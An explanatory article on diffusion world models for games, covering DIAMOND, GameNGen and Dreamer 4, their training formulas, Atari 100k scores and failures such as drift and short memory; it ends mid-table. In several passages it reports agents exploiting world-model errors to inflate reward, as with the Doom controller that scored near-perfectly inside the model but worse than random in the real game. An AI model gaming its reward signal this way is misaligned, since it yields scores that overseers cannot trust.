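# Diffusion world models trained on game and driving video: DIAMOND, GAIA-2 and their limits

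## How a diffusion model generates a world step by step

A world model is a learned program that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. When the observations are video frames, the model can simulate a game or a drive. A person presses a key or turns a wheel, the model generates the frame that should follow, and the cycle repeats. A diffusion world model generates each frame as most current image generators do, by starting from random noise and removing it in steps until an image remains. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, which imitates Atari games and the shooter *Counter-Strike*. The GAIA models, which the British company Wayve has published since 2023, generate driving video.

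### Predicting the next frame

As a formula, a world model is an estimate of the probability

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far, a₁ to aₜ are the actions, and xₜ₊₁ is the frame to come. The estimate takes the form of a probability because the past rarely settles the future: a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. It depends on the whole history because one frame hides too much. A still picture of a ball does not show its speed, and a parked van covers whatever stands behind it. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, add one more input for anything else that steers generation, such as a text prompt or a reference image. The general name for all steering inputs, actions included, is conditioning.

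In practice, the network receives only a recent stretch of frames, called its context window. Once a frame has left the window, it can affect later frames only through traces in the frames that remain.

The policy is the program that chooses the actions, such as a game-playing agent or driving software. A human player can also fill this role. At each step, the policy picks an action, the model generates a frame, and both join the history, which is the input for the next step. The resulting sequence is called a rollout.

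The idea of a world model is much older than diffusion. Liu and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that minds carry a working model of the outside world. Neural-network versions date from the 1980s and 1990s, and the modern line of work starts with Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). In their best-known experiment, an agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from *Doom*. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and trained another to predict the next 64 numbers from the action and the past. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play entirely inside those predictions. In the real game, it survived for 1,092 time steps on average, and the task counts as solved at 750.

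In the same experiment, the controller learned to exploit the model's mistakes, a problem that matters for every later system. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. With almost no randomness, the model's monsters never fired, and the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 inside the model. In the real game it scored 193, slightly worse than random play at 210. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulated game harder and less predictable than the real one. The controller that reached 1,092 in the real game had scored only 918 in the model.

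In *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020), Kim, Zhou and colleagues aimed to replace the game engine. Their system learned *Pac-Man* and a *Doom* environment from screen recordings and key presses, without access to the games' code. It was a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its output from real footage. It also had an external memory, a grid of stored vectors with a pointer that moved as the player moved, so that a corridor would look the same on a second visit. Other work from those years, such as the Dreamer agents, continued to predict compact codes. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), world models that generate video directly began to develop rapidly only in 2023.

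### Removing noise in steps

The technique behind these models came from image generation. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) defined a process that mixes Gaussian noise into an image over 1,000 small increments, leaving about 0.6% of the original image's amplitude at the end. A formula gives the mixture at any noise level directly, so training never has to run through the increments in order. Each training step picks an image, a noise level and a sample of noise, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error when it predicts the noise from the mixture. In principle, the network could predict the clean image instead, since either one can be computed from the other and the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network 1,000 times, removing part of the noise in each pass, or denoising step.

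Turning this into a world model takes two changes: the image becomes the real next frame of a recording, and the network also receives the frames and actions that came before it. Alonso and colleagues train their network D to minimise

E ‖ D(xₜ₊₁ + σε, σ, past frames, past actions) − xₜ₊₁ ‖²

Here ε is random noise, σ sets its strength, and the squared double bars sum the squared differences over all pixels. E is the average over recorded clips, noise levels and noise samples. When σ is small, the input is already close to the correct frame, and the network only has to remove a little noise. A noisy frame with large σ contains almost no information, so the network can do well only by predicting the next frame from the history and the actions. The denoising steps are separate from game time, which advances by one frame only after the model has turned noise into a clean picture.

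Why take several denoising steps and not one? Squared error rewards averages. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pixel will be either black (−1) or white (+1), and that the history leaves both equally likely. Guessing 0, a grey that never occurs, costs an average squared error of 1, while guessing white costs 2. A network that has to answer in one pass will therefore answer with grey, and a whole frame of such answers is a blur. Several passes avoid this. After each one, a simple sampler moves the noisy value part of the way towards the network's guess, lowers the noise level, and runs the network again. With an ideal network, a starting noise level of 2 and a noisy value of 1.00, the arithmetic goes like this:

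| Noise level | Noisy value | Network's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.98 | (finished) |

A single step would have stopped at 0.24, while three steps reach 0.98, which is almost pure white. A starting value of −1.00 would have ended at −0.98. The random starting noise selects one of the possible futures, and the later steps bring the prediction closer to it. When the history already determines the outcome, one step is enough.

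Each pass takes time, however. A game running at 20 frames per second allows 50 milliseconds per frame, or 0.05 milliseconds per pass if each frame takes 1,000 passes. In *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) identify this repeated computation as the main drawback of diffusion compared with single-step generators. Much of the engineering in later world models aims to reduce the number of passes without bringing back the blur.

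### Straight paths and compressed video

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that several newer world models use. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, draw a straight line from a noise sample ε to a data sample x. A point a fraction s of the way along is (1 − s)ε + sx, and the velocity along the line is always x − ε. (They leave a tiny residue of noise at the far end, which changes little.) The network learns to predict that velocity from the point and the value of s, again by squared error:

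E ‖ v((1 − s)ε + sx, s) − (x − ε) ‖²

For a world model, x is the next frame or group of frames, and v also depends on the history and the actions. Generation starts from a noise sample and follows the predicted velocity in steps. In autumn 2022, Liu and Gong published essentially the same construction as rectified flow, in *Flow Straight and Fast*. Lipman and colleagues showed that the usual diffusion processes are special cases of their framework in which the paths are curved, and Lai and colleagues treat the denoising and velocity views as mathematically equivalent.

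A few large steps can follow a straight path without much error, but the trained network produces paths that are less straight than the ones it trains on. For example, a line from noise −0.5 to data +1 and a line from noise +0.5 to data −1 cross at zero, a third of the way along, with velocities of +1.5 and −1.5. At that point the network receives identical inputs with opposite targets, so its best prediction is their average, a velocity of zero. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that such crossings bend the trajectories at generation time. To fix this, Liu and Gong trained again on the noise and data pairs that the first model had produced, which straightened the paths enough to generate good images in a single step.

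Most large video models also save computation by generating video in compressed form. A network called a tokenizer turns video into a smaller array of numbers, the latent. The diffusion or flow model works on latents, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) established this approach for still images. Its encoder shrinks height and width by a chosen factor. With a factor of 8, a frame of 512 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 32, which has 64 times fewer positions, though the real saving is smaller because each position holds several numbers. The decoder is trained with a second network that judges whether small patches look real, because pixel error alone would again produce blur.

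Compression loses detail. Alonso and colleagues point out that a distant traffic light or pedestrian may take up a few pixels and still change what a driver should do. DIAMOND's Atari model therefore works directly on pixels, while GAIA-2 works on compressed latents.

### How errors compound

During ordinary training the history consists only of real frames, but in a rollout it soon consists of generated ones. Each generated frame contains a small error, and the next frame builds on it. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that every new frame places a lane marking 0.1 pixels too far to the left, and that the model also multiplies the displacement inherited from the previous frame by a fixed factor.

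| Factor on inherited error | Displacement after 1 frame | After 10 frames | After 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 pixels | 0.65 pixels | 0.99 pixels |
| 1.0 | 0.1 pixels | 1.0 pixels | 5.0 pixels |
| 1.1 | 0.1 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 116 pixels |

All three models are equally accurate one frame ahead, so a test that supplied a real history each time would not distinguish them. But after fifty frames, which is five seconds of play at ten frames a second, one has settled within a pixel of the truth and another has lost the road altogether. Real errors do not change by a single fixed factor, and they get worse in a way the toy leaves out. The further a history departs from the training recordings, the less reason there is to trust the next prediction. This gradual departure from realistic or correct video is called drift. Several training methods try to reduce it, mostly by training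 the network on imperfect histories.

There is a similar difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests of a policy. An open-loop test compares the policy's predictions with a fixed recording. If driving software steers slightly left at every moment, the recording still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so the errors never add up. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it observes next, so the same errors accumulate and the car drifts off the road. A recording cannot show what the car would have seen after a different action. This is the main reason for wanting a world model in driving, and it is also why the model's responses to unusual actions matter so much.

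### Comparing sets of video

Developers most often measure picture quality with a Fréchet distance, which compares one set of images or videos with another. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the version for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). They passed real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and described each image by the numbers from one of its last layers. They then summarised each set by the mean m and covariance C of those numbers, treated both sets as Gaussian, and computed ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½), where Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single number per image, this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Two sets with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5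 are therefore 0.25 apart, so a generator with realistic but monotonous output still gets a worse score for its lack of variety. The Fréchet Video Distance or FVD, from *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018), applies the same formula to features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in video clips. For both measures, lower is better.

A low Fréchet distance means that two sets resemble each other in the chosen features. The formula does not link a clip to the action that should have caused it, so a driving model that ignored the steering wheel could score well. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Ge and colleagues distorted real videos, applying either the same distortion to every frame or a new one to each. The second method makes a clip flicker, but the usual FVD barely differed between the two versions.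 For images, Lee and Kim found that extra denoising steps improved a score for individual pictures but worsened FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a shift towards simple scenes with a single object.

### Two uses

One use of these models is to train an agent. Alonso and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent plays the real game for a while, the world model trains on everything recorded so far, and the agent then practises inside the model, where it can gain experience without playing more of the real game. This also requires predicting the reward and when the game ends, which a video generator doesn't do, so DIAMOND has a separate network for it. Picture quality matters only as far as it affects what the agent learns, but the agent will exploit flaws in the model that raise its reward, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did.

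The other purpose is to stand in for a game or a test drive, with a person or a finished piece of driving software acting inside the generated video. A human player also needs each frame to arrive on time. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object as numbers and moves the objects by explicit rules. Wang and colleagues argue that current world models instead sample from the visual patterns of their training data, with no guarantee that physical laws hold. In an audit of 163 implemented systems, they found only 6 with an interface for looking up the state of objects or physical quantities while the model runs. Without one, a tester has to work out from the generated video whether two cars touched.

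## DIAMOND: game-playing agents trained inside a diffusion model

DIAMOND learns Atari games by practising inside a diffusion model of each game. Most earlier agents of this kind practised inside models that describe each frame with discrete codes, which are symbols from a fixed list. IRIS, an earlier agent by three of the same researchers, uses 16 codes per frame, and a transformer predicts the next frame's codes one after another. Discrete codes help to limit the build-up of errors because a slightly wrong prediction still rounds to a valid code, but the rounding loses detail. Using more codes would keep more detail but require more transformer passes per frame. Alonso and colleagues instead used a diffusion model to generate each frame directly, as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

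### Practice inside the model

Training runs for 1,000 rounds, and each round has four stages:

1. The agent plays 100 steps of the real game, holding each action for four video frames, and adds them to a store of recordings.
2. The diffusion model trains for 400 updates on short stretches from the whole store.
3. A separate network for rewards and game endings trains on the same store, also for 400 updates.
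4. The agent trains for 400 updates, each on 32 rollouts of 15 steps inside the model. Every rollout starts from four real frames in the store.

During training, the agent takes 100,000 steps in the real game and 192 million in generated ones, or about 1,900 generated steps for each real one. But each generated rollout lasts at most 15 steps, which is 60 Atari frames, or one second of play.

The agent's network has two outputs: the policy, and an estimate V of the rewards still to come. V stands in for everything that would happen after the fifteenth step. The return at step t, which serves as the training target for V, is

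Λₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(xₜ₊₁) + λΛₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the predicted reward, γ is 0.985 and λ is 0.95. If the game ends at step t, the bracket drops out. The factor γ discounts later rewards, so a point 15 steps away counts for about 80% of an immediate one. The policy then makes an action more likely if its return exceeded V and less likely if it fell short. A small bonus for randomness stops the agent from settling on one action too early.

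The diffusion model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size. It receives the last four frames by frame stacking, which combines their colour channels with those of the noisy next frame to make a 15-channel input, three channels per frame. A small network turns the actions and the noise level into factors that rescale and shift the U-Net's internal signals, so an action can affect every part of the image. The whole diffusion model has about 4 million parameters. Alonso and colleagues also tried a larger design that encoded each past frame with a separate network. It did worse on recordings of motorway driving, with an FVD of 299.9 against 80.3 for frame stacking.

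Frame stacking takes little compute, but it gives the diffusion model direct access to only the last four frames. The reward network, by contrast, contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from step to step. It predicts whether the reward is positive, negative or zero and whether the game has ended. Because it is trained separately, its predictions can disagree with the generated frames.

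### Why a few denoising steps are enough

DIAMOND's training run has 400,000 agent updates, with 15 steps in each rollout. One denoising step takes 4.2 milliseconds for a batch on a single RTX 4090 graphics card. At 1,000 denoising steps per frame, as in the original diffusion recipe of Ho and colleagues, generating the rollouts would take about 290 days. With DIAMOND's three denoising steps, it takes less than one day, and the full training run takes 2.9 days.

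A standard diffusion model breaks down with so few steps. Alonso and colleagues therefore used EDM, a formulation that Karras and colleagues published in 2022. EDM builds the predicted clean frame D as a weighted sum of the noisy frame and the output of a network F:

D = c_skip · (noisy frame) + c_out · F

c_skip = σ_data² / (σ_data² + σ²)

c_out = σ · σ_data / √(σ_data² + σ²)

F also receives the noisy frame, rescaled to a standard size, together with the noise level, the past frames and the past actions. The constant σ_data is 0.5 and represents the typical spread of pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. When the noise σ is 5, the skip weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 25), or about 0.01. When σ is 0.05, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0025), or about 0.99. Since D should equal the clean frame, the weights also fix what F has to produce:

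| Noise σ | Skip weight | Weight on F | Target for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.99 × clean frame − 0.10 × noise |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.41 × clean frame − 0.71 × noise |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 × clean frame − 1.00 × noise |

F therefore learns to produce mainly the clean picture under heavy noise and mainly the noise under light noise.

The original recipe, DDPM, trains the network to predict the noise at every level. Under heavy noise, the input is almost entirely noise, so a network can get a low loss by copying its input and may learn little about the picture. The recovered frame is the input minus σ times the predicted noise, so at σ = 5 an error of 0.02 in the network's output becomes an error of 0.1 in the frame. With EDM, the same output error becomes an error of 0.01 in the frame. Generation starts under heavy noise, where DDPM is weakest. Many denoising steps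 can correct a bad start, but three are unlikely to.

To compare DDPM and EDM, Alonso and colleagues trained the same network with each method on 100,000 frames of expert play in *Breakout*. They then generated rollouts of 1,000 steps, using at most ten denoising steps per frame. The DDPM version soon drifted into unrealistic pictures, and faster with fewer denoising steps. The EDM version stayed stable even with one. They also compared rollouts with 400 held-out recordings that used the same actions, and DDPM with ten denoising steps drifted further from the recordings than EDM with one. EDM's rollouts departed from the recordings too, but they turned into a different game of *Breakout*, with no shift in colours. The comparison covers one game with simple and predictable dynamics, and later training methods address drift in harder settings.

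In *Boxing*, one denoising step is not enough. The agent controls the white boxer and the computer controls the black one. The model receives the agent's action as input, so it draws the white boxer sharply even in one step. It does not receive the black boxer's action. Atari games are deterministic in this benchmark, but the model's four input frames do not contain everything that determines his next move, so one step produces a blur of the positions he might take. With three steps, the model draws him in one position. DIAMOND therefore uses three steps in every game.

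Alonso and colleagues also trained agents with a single denoising step on the ten games where DIAMOND had done best. The average score across those games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, fell from 3.05 to 1.96. *Boxing*, *Breakout* and *Road Runner* account for about four fifths of the drop. The *Asterix* score rose from 3,698.5 points to 6,687. The single-step agents had only one training run per game, so differences in individual games may be due to chance.

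### Results on Atari 100k

The benchmark, Atari 100k, consists of 26 games. An agent gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play, while agents without this limit usually train for 500 times as long. Scores in different games have different scales, so researchers convert them into human-normalised scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In *Breakout*, random play scores 1.7, the human reference is 30.5, and DIAMOND scored 132.5. DIAMOND beat random play by 130.8 points and the human reference beat it by 28.8, so DIAMOND's normalised score is 130.8 / 28.8, or 4.54. Its mean normalised score across the 26 games, with five training runs per game, was 1.46, and it beat the human reference in 11 games. Alonso and colleagues reported that 1.46 was the highest mean of any agent trained entirely inside a world model.

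| Game | Random | Human | IRIS | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | DIAMOND, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 83.7 | 31.0 | 132.5 | 4.54 |
| Road Runner | 11.5 | 7,845.0 | 9,614.6 | 15,565.0 | 20,673.2 | 2.64 |
| Asterix | 210.0 | 8,503.3 | 853.6 | 932.0 | 3,698.5 | 0.42 |
| Demon Attack | 152.1 | 1,971.0 | 2,034.4 | 303.0 | 288.1 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 259.1 | 909.0 | 274.1 | 0.05 |
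| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 53.1 | 649.0 | 19.7 | 0.01 |

DIAMOND did well in *Asterix* compared with other agents, but it still played less than half as well as a person. In *Bank Heist* it scored barely more than random play, and in eight of the 26 games its score was less than a tenth of the way from random play to human play.

The mean hides this unevenness. *Boxing*, *Krull*, *Breakout* and *Crazy Climber* contribute 58% of DIAMOND's total. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) singles out the first three as games that learning agents master easily, with scores so far above the human reference that they inflate the mean. The interquartile mean (IQM) limits this effect by averaging only the middle half of the runs pooled from all games. DIAMOND's IQM is 0.64, almost the same as that of STORM, a 2023 agent that practises inside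 a transformer model of discrete codes. STORM's mean is lower, at 1.27, so DIAMOND's advantage comes mostly from a few very high scores.

### Does visual detail explain the gain?

Alonso and colleagues attribute the improvement over IRIS to better visual detail. They trained both world models on the same recordings of expert play and compared the rollouts. In IRIS's rollout of *Asterix*, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again over four consecutive frames. In *Breakout*, bricks and the displayed score changed without cause. DIAMOND's rollouts had none of these faults, and its *Breakout* score rose by the correct 7 points when the ball broke a red brick. An agent needs to tell rewards from enemies to learn to chase one and avoid the other, and DIAMOND scored higher than IRIS in both games. It also used less computation, making 3 network passes per frame compared with 16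 for IRIS.

Visual detail could plausibly explain DIAMOND's higher scores, but the comparison with IRIS doesn't isolate its effect. The two differ in network type and in how they represent the past, as well as in whether they use codes. On the benchmark, DIAMOND scored higher in 18 games and IRIS in 8. IRIS scored seven times as much as DIAMOND in *Demon Attack*, a shooting game with small targets, where detail should help. The single-step result in *Asterix* doesn't fully fit the explanation either, although it comes from one run.

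*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests this more closely. It keeps DIAMOND's design as far as possible, including the four-step history, but moves diffusion from pixels to a latent with a twelfth as many numbers. The encoder is trained on errors in predicting the next latent and the reward, not on reproducing the image, so nothing in its training pushes it to keep details that help with neither prediction. If this theory of visual detail were right, JEDI should have performed worse than DIAMOND. Its mean score was nearly the same, 1.450 against 1.459, and training took 38 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 98 for DIAMOND.

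JEDI and DIAMOND have matching average scores, but they do well in different games. JEDI gained most where DIAMOND had been close to random play, especially in shooting games with many possible actions, while DIAMOND kept its lead in games it already played well. Lim and colleagues suggest this may be because DIAMOND's agent has to learn to interpret raw images as well as to play, whereas JEDI's agent receives a representation already suited to prediction. They also trained with two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game, which favors JEDI somewhat. Still, JEDI's results are evidence against the idea that an agent needs every pixel. How the latent is learned seems to matter more. In a test on five games, the variant whose latent came from a separately trained tokenizer scored worst.

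### Adding memory

DIAMOND's four-frame window is a likely cause of some of its failures. *EDELINE* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the problem in a simple grid world. An agent turned left four times and then stood still for four steps. By then, the window contained only the idle frames, and the next frame DIAMOND generated had an extra key in the room.

EDELINE adds a recurrent network of a type called Mamba, which folds each new frame and action into a running summary of fixed size:

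hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ, aₜ)

The diffusion model receives this summary and the last four frames, and it predicts the reward and whether the game ends without a separate network. Lee and colleagues also introduced weights that automatically balance image errors against reward errors during training.

EDELINE's mean on Atari 100k was 1.87 and its IQM 0.94, and it beat the human reference in 13 games. Its score was 854.0 in *Bank Heist*, against DIAMOND's 19.7, and 12,780.8 in *Hero*, against 5,621.8. Lee and colleagues credit these two gains to memory and the balancing weights. Without the weights, the mean was 1.67, so almost half of the gain over DIAMOND depends on a change unrelated to memory. *Bank Heist* is also among the games where JEDI improved most on DIAMOND, although JEDI's world model still has a four-step window. Lim and colleagues observed that their agent re-entered the game's maps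 to collect easy banks and avoided the *fire* action that destroys its own car, whereas DIAMOND's did not. DIAMOND's low score in *Bank Heist* may therefore have had more than one cause. In *Frostbite*, EDELINE scored 286.8 against DIAMOND's 274.1, so this kind of memory does not fix whatever limits DIAMOND there. EDELINE's averages come from three runs per game, against DIAMOND's five.

### The best scores on the benchmark

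Even with memory, agents trained inside diffusion models do not lead Atari 100k. The strongest results come from agents that learn without a world model and from agents that use a learned model to search ahead before each move. BBF (2023), which has no world model, trains a large network many times on each recorded step and periodically resets part of it. EfficientZero predicts compact states rather than images and uses them to compare possible sequences of moves. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that it reached a mean score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints, and beat DreamerV3 in 50 of 66 tasks.

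*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reported an IQM of 1.070, against 1.045 for BBF. Its agent has no world model either. The agent averages several networks that estimate the value of each action, and it resets layers whose parameters have grown out of proportion. It beat the human reference in 14 games, but BBF has a higher mean score.

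| Agent | Practises inside | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | model of discrete codes | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| STORM | model of discrete codes | 1.27 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DIAMOND | pixel diffusion model | 1.46 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| EDELINE | pixel diffusion model with memory | 1.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| BBF | no model | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| Chen and colleagues | no model | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

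Published IQMs are not always directly comparable because they can be calculated differently. Alonso and colleagues list BBF's IQM as 1.139, which would put it ahead of the newer agent. That figure comes from trimming the 26 per-game averages, whereas the usual method trims individual runs. The same calculation would give DIAMOND an IQM of 0.76 instead of 0.64.

Training compute also affects the ranking. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF networks and raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96, using about eight times the compute. Both figures are below BBF's published result because the team could run only two training updates per game step, and BBF does best with eight.

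DIAMOND's position in this table depends on its learning algorithm as well as the quality of its world model. Alonso and colleagues point out that BBF's resets and EfficientZero's search are separate techniques that one could combine with a diffusion model.

### From Atari to Minecraft

In Minecraft, every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch without learning from human play. It needed up to 100 million steps in the game.

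Its successor, Dreamer 4, plays the real game only when it is tested. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a world model with 2 billion parameters that learns from recordings and generates compressed video with a variant of flow matching. The agent practises inside this model, which has a context of 192 frames, compared with DIAMOND's four. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. Using a hundredth of the data, it did much better than the offline version of VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned from recorded play.

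The agent that practised in the world model after imitating the recordings did better than agents that only imitated them, so the practice helped. Imitation also worked better when the agent started from the world model's internal representations than when it started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose Google model, or from scratch. Part of Dreamer 4's success therefore comes from what the network learned about Minecraft video, independently of its use as a simulator.

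### What an agent's score measures

Unlike Dreamer 4, DIAMOND had fresh play in every round with which to correct its model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They retrained DIAMOND on *Pong*, where scores range from −21 to 21, and their agent averaged 19.7. They then froze the finished world model and trained a new agent from scratch inside it, using the same learning procedure. The new agent averaged −9.6 in the real game.

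The scores of four other agents with different kinds of world model also fell, three of them by 31 points or more. STORM's went from 18.7 to −21.0. Lu and colleagues ran the full benchmark for every model except DIAMOND, which needed too much compute. For each model they ran, the new agent did worse than the original in at least 22 of the 26 games. Each original agent came from a single training run, and the new DIAMOND agent's results varied widely from game to game, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction is consistent.

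A world model can evidently produce a strong agent without being a reliable copy of the game. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mainly supplies extra practice close to what the agent already does, while each round of real play corrects the mistakes that matter at that moment. DIAMOND's settings fit this account because its rollouts last one second and always begin in a recorded situation. A new agent that starts with nearly random play and learns from the model alone can exploit the model's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent did, because no real play corrects them. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world models partway through training while the agents continued to practise. DIAMOND and DreamerV3 then got worse, but Simulus, another of the five agents, did not, so the explanation covers only some of the cases.

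How good a world model looks depends on which agent plays inside it. When Lu and colleagues let the original agents play inside their own models, the video looked consistent. When they used an independent controller that had learned on real *Pong*, faults appeared in all five models. In DIAMOND's video, the player's paddle disappeared. This also qualifies the argument from visual detail, since working directly on pixels did not guarantee that the most important objects stayed in the video. Squared error weights every pixel equally, and the ball in *Pong* covers very few of them. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors around the ball and retrained the DIAMOND world model on a fixed set of recordings. The scores of new agents trained inside it rose from −9.6 to −1.0, still far below the original agent's 19.7.

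A low score is equally hard to interpret. In *Private Eye*, DIAMOND scored 114.3, against a human reference of 69,571.3. The game spans many scenes, and points beyond the first few are far from the start. An agent that never reaches them collects no data there for the world model to learn from, however well the model predicts what it has seen. In *Freeway*, a player earns nothing until a chicken has crossed an entire road, and DreamerV3 scored 0.0 where DIAMOND scored 33.3. Such a gap can arise because one agent happened to reach a first reward and the other didn't, so it is weak evidence of which model generates more accurate images.

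## Playable models of three-dimensional games

An agent's score depends on both the agent and the world model, so people can judge the model more directly by playing inside it or comparing its frames with the real game's. Alonso and colleagues made this possible for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a team shooter with three-dimensional maps. They trained DIAMOND's diffusion model, without its agent, on recordings of people playing online.

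### Counter-Strike on one graphics card

The recordings come from a single map, *Dust II*, at 16 frames per second. Alonso and colleagues trained on 5 million frames, or 87 hours of play, and held back another 8 hours for testing. To save computation, they shrank each frame from 280 by 150 pixels to 56 by 30. The main model predicts the next small frame in three denoising steps, using the player's keyboard and mouse input. A second diffusion model, the upsampler, then enlarges the frame to its original size in ten steps. Together, the two models have 381 million parameters, compared with 4 million for the Atari model. Training took 12 days on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

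On the older RTX 3090, the system generates 10 frames a second. Each frame covers a sixteenth of a second of the original game, so play runs at about five eighths of normal speed. The small frames also lose detail, which the upsampler has to estimate. For example, an opponent 20 pixels tall in the recording shrinks to 4 pixels.

Rollouts stayed stable for hundreds of frames, or tens of seconds of play at this speed. Alonso and colleagues also described several failures. For example, the picture drifts more often in parts of the map that players seldom visit, because the model has few examples of those places and makes larger errors there.

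The model also fails when the player walks up to a wall or loses sight of the surroundings, and may then generate a new weapon or a different part of the map. DIAMOND's four-frame window covers only a quarter of a second at this frame rate. After a moment at the wall, every frame in the window shows the same bare surface, which could belong to many places, and the model generates one of them.

The model also lets a player jump again in mid-air, which the real game does not allow. Alonso and colleagues explain that it learned how a jump changes the view and applied that change whenever the player pressed the jump key. Players pressed the key in mid-air too rarely in the recordings for the model to learn that the game ignores it.

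DIAMOND's developers expected more data and a larger model to fix many of the Counter-Strike model's faults, but not its lack of memory. If a player faces a wall long enough to fill the model's window of past frames, a larger model with the same window would still receive only images of the wall. The developers left measuring the model's performance numerically to later work, so the evidence for it consists of sample images and observations from people playing it.

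### GameNGen and the human test

In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2025) describe and evaluate GameNGen, which simulates the 1993 shooter *DOOM* at 320 by 240 pixels. They could not record enough human play, so they trained an agent to play the game and recorded its whole training, from random first attempts to skilled play. They wanted varied data rather than a high score, so they rewarded the agent for play that resembled a person's or at least covered many situations.

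The generator is an adapted version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image model. Valevski and colleagues replaced its text input with the player's actions. It also receives the last 64 frames and actions, or 3.2 seconds of play, in compressed form. They trained it on 70 million examples from the agent's recordings, adding noise to the past frames to reduce drift. DIAMOND's 5 million frames are about 7% of the 70 million examples in the GameNGen conference paper, although The Decoder, in *AI model simulates Counter-Strike with 10 FPS on a single RTX 3090*, reported that DIAMOND used only 0.5% as much data as GameNGen.

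GameNGen runs on one TPU, a Google chip for neural networks. Each denoising step takes 10 milliseconds, as does decoding the latent, so a frame made with four steps takes 50 milliseconds, which gives 20 frames per second. Using more than four steps did not improve the images. Valevski and colleagues also trained a single-step version, which reached 50 frames per second with slightly worse images.

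They measured image similarity with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is

10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

in decibels, for pixel values from 0 to 255. Higher is better. When GameNGen predicted one frame from 64 real ones, it scored 29.43, which corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels out of 255. Valevski and colleagues compare this to a heavily compressed JPEG image. They also report 0.249 on LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and for which lower is better.

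Both scores measure a single step predicted from a real history. In a rollout, the generated game soon diverges from the recording, mostly because the player moves at a slightly different speed in each. Even a sharp, plausible frame then scores badly because everything in it has shifted. Valevski and colleagues therefore also evaluated rollouts with FVD, which was 114 for 16-frame clips and 186 for 32-frame clips.

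PSNR is also a poor measure of memory. In a series of shorter training runs, it rose only from 22.26 with a 4-frame history to 22.36 with a 64-frame history. Yet Valevski and colleagues found it easy to create situations in which 64 frames were too few. The average probably hides these failures because the last few frames are usually enough to predict the next one.

Another comparison supports the explanation of why DIAMOND drifts in rarely visited places. Valevski and colleagues trained one model on the agent's play and another on random play, then tested both on recordings of people. They sorted the examples by distance from the player's starting position and calculated PSNR three seconds into a rollout:

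| Distance from start | Trained on agent's play | Trained on random play |
|---|---|---|
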